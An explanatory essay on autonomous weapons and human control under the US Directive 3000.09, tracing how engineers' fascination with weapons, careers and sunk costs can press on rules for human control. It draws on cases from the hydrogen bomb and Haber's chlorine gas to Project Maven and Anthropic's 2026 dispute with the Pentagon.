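# Why militaries and engineers want to use new weapons, and how this weakens human control of autonomous weapons

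## Autonomous weapons, human control and the wish to use a weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Navies and armies have had some for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and engineers are now working on versions for much wider use. Governments, lawyers and soldiers disagree about how much control a person must keep over them. Much of that dispute is about what the machines can do and what the law allows. Another question is whether builders' and commanders' wish to use a weapon, apart from any need for it, can gradually weaken a rule that a person must decide on killing.

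Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, calls the temptation to take the human out of the lethal decision "real and growing" in *We Shot the Wrong People*. During a long firefight in 2009, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. He authorised them to fire, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos grants that software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped him, but he still argues that a person should make the decision. People may want to let the machine decide because they soberly judge that it would do better than he did, but they may also have other reasons.

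### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use similar definitions, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, treats this definition as the predominant one. There is less agreement about borderline cases. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a 2019 Red Cross report that found no clear technical line between "automated" and "autonomous" systems.

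Most of the difficulty comes from the word "select". In the directive, selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. If an operator has done that, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even when software tracks the target, times the shot and steers the missile. A drone that an operator sends after three tanks on a screen is therefore semi-autonomous. The same drone would be autonomous if the operator sent it to find and destroy any tank of that model, because a model of tank is not a specific group. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view, so the classification depends partly on how people use the missile.

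### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person as in, on or out of the loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out that these three positions are not agreed legal categories. The same weapon can also be switched from one position to another.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones, which chase Shahed-type attack drones, work this way. According to the country's defence ministry, the operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor then guides itself.

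A weapon has a human on the loop when it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that has protected ships since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. Michael Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a sailor normally controls the gun directly but switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. The gun then engages them faster than any human could. Navy ships have used Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

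With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the particular attack or can stop it. A drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians may be an example. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station and onboard software then selected the exact target, probably the propane tanks. Investigators based this on wreckage that included an Nvidia computer and what looked like image-recognition software. Russia has not publicly confirmed this account. Even if it is correct, it is arguable whether humans were out of the loop, because operators had already chosen the station.

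Phalanx is one of several weapons that can, under defined conditions, attack without a person firing each shot. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, also lists the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-type loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised automatic modes, for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. So a rule that someone must approve every shot has never applied to all weapons. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds to decide, would exempt urgent defence.

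Older systems such as Phalanx follow fixed if-then instructions, so engineers can trace the causes of accidents, some of which have been fatal. Newer systems learn from data, and their errors are harder to predict when conditions differ from the training examples. Developers also want to use autonomous weapons in more complex environments. Horowitz favours more autonomy and Ramos distrusts it, but both think machines can cope far better with open sky than with ground combat. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

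A person's place in the loop is also a poor measure of human control, which is a person's real ability to understand, decide on and stop an attack. An operator who accepts every target on a screen, with no time to check any of them, is in the loop but has very little control. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic under missile attack, with no friendly aircraft nearby, may still have a good deal of control without approving individual shots.

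### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a rewritten version on 25 January 2023. A further update is due under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No treaty sets a common standard. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

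The 2023 text requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines terms as minor as "operating state" but does not define this phrase, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

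Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, takes it to require that a person make an informed decision before force is used. He imagines a missile for air combat where radio links have failed. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target with an image-recognition algorithm and cannot be called back. Horowitz considers the two human decisions enough. The directive does not require a human "in the loop", a phrase that Horowitz says was left out intentionally, and it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

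The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop, but officials often talk as if it did. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be a fair account of what the department does in practice.

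The directive does require testing, including for semi-autonomous weapons. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to see what the system is doing and know how to switch it off. Later changes to the software require new tests. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than eliminating them.

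Some autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must agree before fielding. The reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. Before fielding, they also look for proof from tests and training. If developers substantially change the algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets of an approved weapon, they must apply again.

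Four categories escape the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at materiel (equipment, including missiles);
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

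Phalanx is exempt because it defends crewed ships. A sentry gun that picked out people by itself would not be exempt, because people are not materiel. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions at all. Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 text's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons permitted weapons meant to kill people, as long as developers could classify them as semi-autonomous. The 2023 text keeps that exemption.

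It also keeps a waiver that lets any of the four reviewing officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to set the senior review aside in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover testing or the clause on human judgment.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the Pentagon's review restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the Pentagon's review. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss particular weapons with DefenseScoop. The public record is consistent with the military services dropping doubtful projects before they reach the reviewers, but also with the services defining projects so as to avoid review.

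### Attraction and military necessity

Attraction is a wish to build or use a weapon that does not depend on its expected military benefit. An engineer may want to see a design work, a firm may need the sale, and an officer may hold a belief about how real soldiers fight. Such people may well expect a benefit too. The point is that their wish would survive if the benefit shrank. Military necessity is the rival explanation: forces use the weapon because the enemy or the battlefield requires it. (Lawyers use the same phrase for a doctrine in the law of war, which is a separate matter.)

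There is a serious case that militaries need autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, making a drone that depends on the link useless. Horowitz cites this experience from Ukraine as a reason for revising the directive, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, though it wants tighter limits, calls lost communications the strongest argument for autonomy. Speed is another argument. NDTV reports that the US targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 forecasts that fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

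It is less clear how much autonomy these needs justify. Mother Jones reports that software takes control of many drones in Ukraine for the last 500 metres, and Transformer describes the Bumblebee drone, which completes its attack alone once a person has selected the target. Both designs get round jamming near the target and still leave the choice of target to a person. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that drones need to steer themselves, but weaker evidence that they need to choose whom or what to attack. A force hunting moving targets far beyond radio range would have a stronger case for letting drones make that choice.

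Most real decisions mix the two motives, including the newest American one. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives military reasons: cheap precision weapons have spread, expensive platforms are hard to sustain, and drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. These are good reasons to buy drones, although the casualty figure has little bearing on whether a person should pick the targets. The command would also create posts and budgets. A Senate committee's similar plan includes a separate budget line and dedicated career fields, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This doesn't make the command a mistake, but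 an officer who has spent ten years in such a career field will have reason to favour autonomous weapons whatever the next war looks like. Separating the motives requires evidence of timing and behaviour, such as whether the wish for a weapon came before the need or outlasted it.

### From wanting a weapon to loosening a rule

Attraction could reach a rule on human control through a chain of five steps.

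1. People and organisations come to want a weapon. This can happen well before any official review, because the directive leaves research, prototypes and experiments free. When the senior reviewers first see a weapon, its makers may have had a working model for years.
2. Money and careers attach to it. Cancelling it now has a price for identifiable people, who can lobby, testify and write requirements.
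3. Forces use it. Project Agincourt, the Pentagon programme that is to build the new command, gives developers a direct reason to seek this. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes its leaders as promising that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow and which they cut.
4. The human step slows the weapon. Once a machine can find and strike a target in seconds, the wait for approval becomes the most visible delay.
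5. The rule about that step comes under pressure. Officials may rewrite it, read it more loosely, grant waivers, or leave it in place while operators approve whatever the machine proposes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the middle of this chain similarly, saying that programmes "acquire constituencies" and that "doctrine adapts to available capabilities rather than the reverse". The group campaigns for early legislation, so it has an interest in making this claim, and only specific historical cases can confirm it.

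The chain can also break. Testing in competitions and combat may lead militaries to drop a weapon supported only by enthusiasm. Reviewers can refuse to approve a weapon, and officers such as Ramos can argue against handing the decision to a machine at all.

Steps three to five look the same when the need is genuine, which is a harder problem for the thesis. A navy under missile attack also finds the human too slow, so it switches Phalanx to automatic. Pressure on a rule therefore doesn't prove attraction to a weapon. The evidence for attraction has to come from the first two steps, from what people wanted and stood to gain before the battlefield gave them a reason. Horowitz's own argument could easily be mistaken for a sign of attraction. He wants the Pentagon to drop the language of humans "in the loop" because officers who wrongly believe this is a requirement hold back useful weapons.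 That puts pressure on a norm of human approval, but the reason he gives is a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

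## Why engineers want to see their weapons work

Engineers can want a weapon to work for the same reason they want to solve any hard problem. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs, described this desire in April 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. He testified that people who come across something "technically sweet" simply build it, and start arguing about its use only once it has worked.

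Oppenheimer said that the atomic bomb had gone that way, but he was explaining his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against building it, and his accusers treated that advice as a sign of disloyalty. Between 1949 and 1951, physicists at Los Alamos found a much better design, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He testified that he could hardly imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known of that design. He was claiming that a good design ended the opposition, and the historical record is full enough to test that claim.

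### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1951

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, reviewed its whole programme. In a memorandum to the president, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, it asked whether to develop a "Super" bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The commission put the question to Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee (1949), and none of the eight members at the meeting endorsed a high-priority programme to develop the bomb.

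Some of their reasons were technical. The bomb would probably need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, to start the reaction. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and many might be necessary. The members could not tell whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than ordinary atomic bombs. Even so, they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

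Their moral reasons were blunter. Six members, Oppenheimer among them, wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too. Both groups thought the existing atomic stockpile was enough to answer a Soviet Super. In the same report, the members urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not pacifists.

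The members met again in December and none changed their minds. Meanwhile, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied hard against the committee's advice, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an account of the case. On 31 January 1950, President Truman told the commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or super bomb".

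Calculations in 1950 suggested that the original design for the hydrogen bomb would need far more tritium than its supporters had assumed and would probably fail anyway. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a different design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the hydrogen fuel before it ignites. Oppenheimer and other leading advisers backed it at a meeting in Princeton that June. The first full test, in November 1952, released roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

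The response of the bomb's moral opponents in 1951 fits Oppenheimer's account very well. Their objection had nothing to do with whether the bomb was hard to build. A weapon of genocide that works reliably is worse than one that might fail, so those who held the objection firmly should have objected more loudly then, but most of them did not.

But much else had changed. Truman had decided the matter more than a year before the new design existed, so by 1951 an adviser who objected was resisting a presidential order. In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and officials had to assume that Moscow knew the early American ideas for the Super. Soviet physicists were already working on their own, and in 1953 they tested a device that drew part of its energy from fusion. The Korean War began in June 1950. Fermi, who had called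 the weapon evil the previous autumn, spent part of that summer at Los Alamos calculating whether the old design, which nobody could have called sweet, would burn. Hans Bethe, who had refused to join the project, started to help with the same design after the war broke out, hoping by his own account to prove the bomb impossible.

Supporters of the bomb gave fear as their motive. In testimony printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* in 1954, the physicist Luis Alvarez said he dreaded waking up one day to pictures of such an explosion off the coast of Siberia.

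Oppenheimer's own testimony also needs to be read with care, because his career depended on the hearing and a change of mind over a technical matter was safer to admit than a moral objection to a weapon the president had ordered. In the cross-examination, which Time also printed, he first suggested that his opposition was not permanent. When the board's lawyer read him the sentence about never producing a super bomb, he conceded that the passage opposed the programme itself, and not merely a crash effort. The arguing also continued before the technical success, although his remark implies that it waited until afterwards. In 1952 he chaired a State Department panel that urged the government to put off the first test.

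The new design therefore explains less than his famous sentence suggests. It had no part in the decision to build the bomb, but it probably explains why so few advisers reopened the question in 1951 and why Los Alamos then moved so fast. The example also covers only building and testing, since no country has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war.

### Los Alamos after the German bomb

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb had joined the project because they feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, some of them could see that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had already been shocked in March, when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.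 John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat for the journal *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that curiosity was the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He considered all of these scientists a minority with a conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let other people decide.

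Rotblat wrote this about forty years later, from informal conversations, and he disagreed with the people he described. Nina Byers (2002) offers some independent support in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*. She recalls that Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, told the BBC late in life that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined. She also found that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to go on.

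Secrecy made it hard for Rotblat's colleagues to follow his example, because they did not know why he had left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing Rotblat of spying. Its claims soon collapsed, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone his reasons for leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

The curious scientists who stayed out of the debate until the test may not have foreseen that they would join it after the main recommendation had been made. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists advising on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. The test came six weeks later, on 16 July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after that, on 6 August.

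The project still had a purpose, though, after Germany's failure removed the reason that had brought many scientists to it, because the government still had a war with Japan to win. Byers cites minutes from May 1943 in which the project's military committee already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. Groves's memo of a conversation in March 1945 records agreement that the defeat of Germany would end the race without ending "the necessity for going ahead". Groves added that holding back would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Officials were also concerned about the money already spent. The scientists kept working out of curiosity, but it would be hard to show that their curiosity determined the target or the date.

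### Haber persuades the German army

In the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber had to persuade the German army to use poison gas, whereas at Los Alamos the government wanted the weapon from the start. Haber directed a chemistry institute in Berlin and was already famous for a method of making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. In the winter of 1914–15 he proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it into the enemy's trenches. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, was willing to try it, but most army commanders on the Western Front were not. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria pointed out that the wind in Flanders usually blew towards the German lines, so the Allies would gain more from gas once they had copied it.

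Duke Albrecht of Württemberg, who commanded the army facing Ypres in Belgium, agreed to try the gas. Berthold von Deimling, whose corps was to take part, wrote in his memoirs that the idea of poisoning the enemy like rats repelled him, but that he set his feelings aside because the gas might win Ypres. Haber went to the front, supervised the installation of nearly 6,000 cylinders and recruited scientists for the special gas troops. After weeks of waiting for the right wind, the troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine on 22 April 1915. French and Algerian soldiers fled or choked, and a gap several kilometres wide opened in the Allied line. The German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had few reserves ready to advance through the gap. Five months later the British released their own chlorine at Loos.

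Haber's case is the clearest example of a builder's enthusiasm bringing a weapon into use. The sceptical commanders had not asked for gas, and without a persistent expert they would probably not have tried it on that scale in that month. But Haber's motives were mixed. Germany was short of shells, the front had stopped moving, and he was an ardent patriot who believed that gas could end the war quickly. His work after the war is better evidence that the weapons themselves attracted him. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having chemical weapons, but he went on advising secret work on them in the 1920s, when Germany was not at war.

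### The Chicago scientists object

James Franck was one of the physicists who served in Haber's gas unit. Thirty years later, as a refugee in the United States, he led the best-known attempt by weapons scientists to prevent the use of their own weapon.

Franck worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the part of the atomic project that had built the first reactor. According to Byers, the laboratory had solved its main problems by 1944, work had slowed, and people had time to talk about what would come after the war. They did so despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. Many of them spoke up about the use of the bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos were similar people working on the same weapon, but they still had a problem to solve and mostly kept quiet about its use. The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, Chicago had Leo Szilard, a physicist who was a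 tireless organiser.

Franck's committee sent its report to the secretary of war on 11 June 1945. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) names Eugene Rabinowitch as the report's main author and notes its warning that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. The committee expected little military benefit from a surprise attack on Japan. It feared that such an attack would make an arms race with the Soviet Union impossible to prevent, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016). It proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

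The official answer to the scientists' objection came from a panel of four leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi. They replied to the proposal within days, saying that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

In July Szilard tried petitioning President Truman. Howard Gest, who signed the petition at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, recalls that it said the United States should not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Groves's office held the petition until the start of August, and Truman seems not to have seen it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

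That same month Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, had its scientists polled on what to do with the bomb. Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, puts the number eligible at about 250. The memo by Farrington Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, records 150 votes on five options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
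| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

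Both sides can cite these results. Only 15% chose immediate use in whatever way the military found best, which is close to what happened. But 87% chose an option that allowed full use in the end, and the other 13% would have ruled out military use. The ballot did not define the "military demonstration" in the most popular option, so some voters may have pictured an empty bay as the target and others a naval base with sailors in it.

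The poll shows that people can build a weapon without wanting to see it used on an enemy. Most of these scientists wanted to see the bomb work, and a test or a demonstration would have satisfied that wish. But nothing they wrote changed the date or the targets.

### Google staff and Project Maven

Weapons scientists in 1945 worked under military secrecy for a single employer. Many of the engineers whose software militaries now want are employed by companies with millions of other customers, which gives these engineers more room to object.

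In 2017 Google took a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Employees wrote an open letter to the chief executive in April 2018, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". More than 3,000 signed within weeks, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

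By the standards of 1945, the protest succeeded quickly and completely, but only against Google. The Pentagon continued with other contractors, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, and Maven grew into a much larger system. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. The protest affected who did the work and, for some years, what Google would sell, but there is no sign that it kept Maven out of use.

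### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, bears directly on autonomous weapons. In this case, the company's leaders objected. According to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

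The talks broke down in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon was threatening to end Anthropic's contract, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not "in good conscience accede". His reasons were narrower than those of the Google protesters. In its statement, Anthropic called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" as well. It objected that today's AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that proper oversight is missing. It offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, and said that the Pentagon had not accepted. Transformer notes that Anthropic had reportedly also pitched for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, so a company can evidently be drawn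 to a weapon and still object to fielding it early.

The Pentagon's case was largely about who makes military decisions. Amodei had accepted, in remarks carried by the German broadcaster DW, that the department makes them and private companies do not, except in "a narrow set of cases". The department rejected those exceptions. In March it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was still defending these decisions on television in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage, he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much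 broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition, and the public record does not establish which description is right.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations for violating the First Amendment. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted report, quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

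On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains the reasoning. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing work the department believed it had paid for, because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

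On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover almost any government contractor. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. By early December the court had not announced a decision, so the second designation stands.

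The refusal has had little visible effect on what the military does. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the order to blacklist Anthropic. Its terms limit directing autonomous weapons, but Transformer considers the limit weak. OpenAI says a person will stay in the loop "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person in the loop, so the clause may add very little. The Pentagon also kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Michael says the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities".

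The financial cost of Anthropic's refusal is hard to judge. The company estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November. A firm with many civilian customers can survive such a refusal, but a start-up that sells only to the military probably could not.

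### Whether fascination or objection counted for more

Engineers' fascination with weapons has had more effect on which weapons exist and how soon than on whether they are used. Only Haber's case plainly shows an effect on use. In the other cases, officials decided to use the weapons for their own reasons, and the engineers' curiosity mattered mainly because it kept them working and led them to put off their questions.

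Objections have had even less effect on use, and the reason seems to be how many people have to agree more than how strongly they feel. Haber needed only one army commander to agree, but an objector has to be hard to replace, or everyone who could take over the work has to refuse too. Rotblat's colleagues finished the bomb without him, Palantir was ready to work on Maven, and OpenAI signed within hours. The unanimous committee of 1949 came closest to stopping a weapon, because it gave its advice before the weapon existed and its members were among the few people who understood the physics, but it delayed the president's decision by only about three months.

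Objectors have sometimes had more influence later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the Franck Report the seminal document on nuclear arms control. Decades after the 1949 committee, the physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that it had been basically right. If Anthropic wins its case, other suppliers could set limits with less fear of being blacklisted, though the Pentagon could still buy from firms that set none.

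## Money already spent and the need to prove a weapon in combat

Curiosity kept many scientists working on the atomic bomb, but the officials above them also worried about the cost. They had spent nearly $2 billion, and very few members of Congress knew what the money was for. It was a sunk cost, which is money or effort already spent that nobody can recover. Economists hold that decisions should depend only on future costs and benefits, but people find past spending hard to ignore, and the obvious way to show that a weapon was worth the money is to use it.

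### The radar-blank plane

The best-known experiment on sunk costs is in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). American college students were asked to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a "radar-blank" plane, one that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling a radar-blank plane that is much faster and far more economical. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the money to finish its own plane, 41 of 48 students (85%) said yes.

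Other students read a version in which the company had not yet spent anything on such a plane. An employee suggests using the last $1 million of the research budget to build one, although the same superior rival plane is already on sale. Of 60 students, 10 said yes (17%). Both groups were deciding whether to put $1 million into a plane that few customers would want, so the difference seems to come from the money already spent.

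The two stories don't match perfectly. Finishing the old project yields a $10 million plane, while the new project yields a $1 million plane, which may sound shoddy. Arkes and Blumer therefore gave a third group the second story with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. That dealt with the shoddiness, but these students also had ten times as much left to spend. Arkes and Blumer thought their simpler tests were cleaner. In one, a university theatre sold season tickets at full price to some customers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, against about 3.3 for those with a discount. The effect wore off over the last five plays, when there was no significant difference.

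Past spending also changed what the students believed. Those who had already invested in the plane put its chance of financial success at 41% on average, and those who had not put it at 34%. So an official who defends an expensive weapon may sincerely think it more useful than a newcomer would, which makes attraction hard to detect by asking people for their reasons. The effect also appears in people who were not responsible for the spending. When students judged the plane as outsiders to an imaginary Acme Airlines, 64% would have finished it and 5% would have started it. Legislators who had no part in choosing a weapon can therefore be as reluctant to cancel it as the people who chose it.

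Later research mostly supports the basic effect. A meta-analysis of 98 measurements (Roth and colleagues, 2014) found it robust. The explanation is less secure. Arkes and Blumer thought that people carry on because stopping would look wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a preregistered replication of three later studies by Arkes on that idea, reproduced the results of two. *Wronging past rights* extends the bias to moral judgment, arguing that people persist in harmful and probably futile acts because they have already invested in them. Its real-world example is the American interrogation programme after 2001, which cost well over $300 million and continued for years after early reports that its methods did not work.

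Most of this evidence comes from student volunteers who spent a few minutes on an imaginary problem. A defence ministry has months to decide, and accountants and critics who question its decisions. It also has jobs and reputations at stake, which the students did not. The experiments therefore don't show how large the effect is in a real weapons programme.

### Two billion dollars and Hiroshima

In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the American war economy, warned President Roosevelt that spending on the atomic bomb was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success. If the project failed, he wrote, relentless investigation and criticism would follow. He added that even eminent scientists may continue a project rather than admit that it has failed, and he suggested a review by scientists from outside the project.

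By the end of May he was citing the same spending as a reason to use the bomb. Leo Szilard, the Chicago physicist who tried to stop the bombing, visited him and later recalled him asking how the government would get Congress to pay for atomic research without showing results for the money already spent. The soldiers in charge had similar worries. General Groves recalls in his memoirs that a fellow general joked that the two of them should buy houses near the Capitol, since they would spend the rest of their lives in front of congressional committees. When Truman announced the bombing on 6 August, he mentioned the $2 billion and called the project "the greatest scientific gamble in history".

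Two senior admirals later attributed the decision to this sort of pressure. William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wrote in his 1950 memoir that the scientists and others wanted to make the test "because of the vast sums that had been spent on the project". William Halsey, who commanded the Third Fleet off Japan, told reporters in 1946 that the first bomb was an unnecessary experiment. He said the scientists had a "toy" and wanted to try it out.

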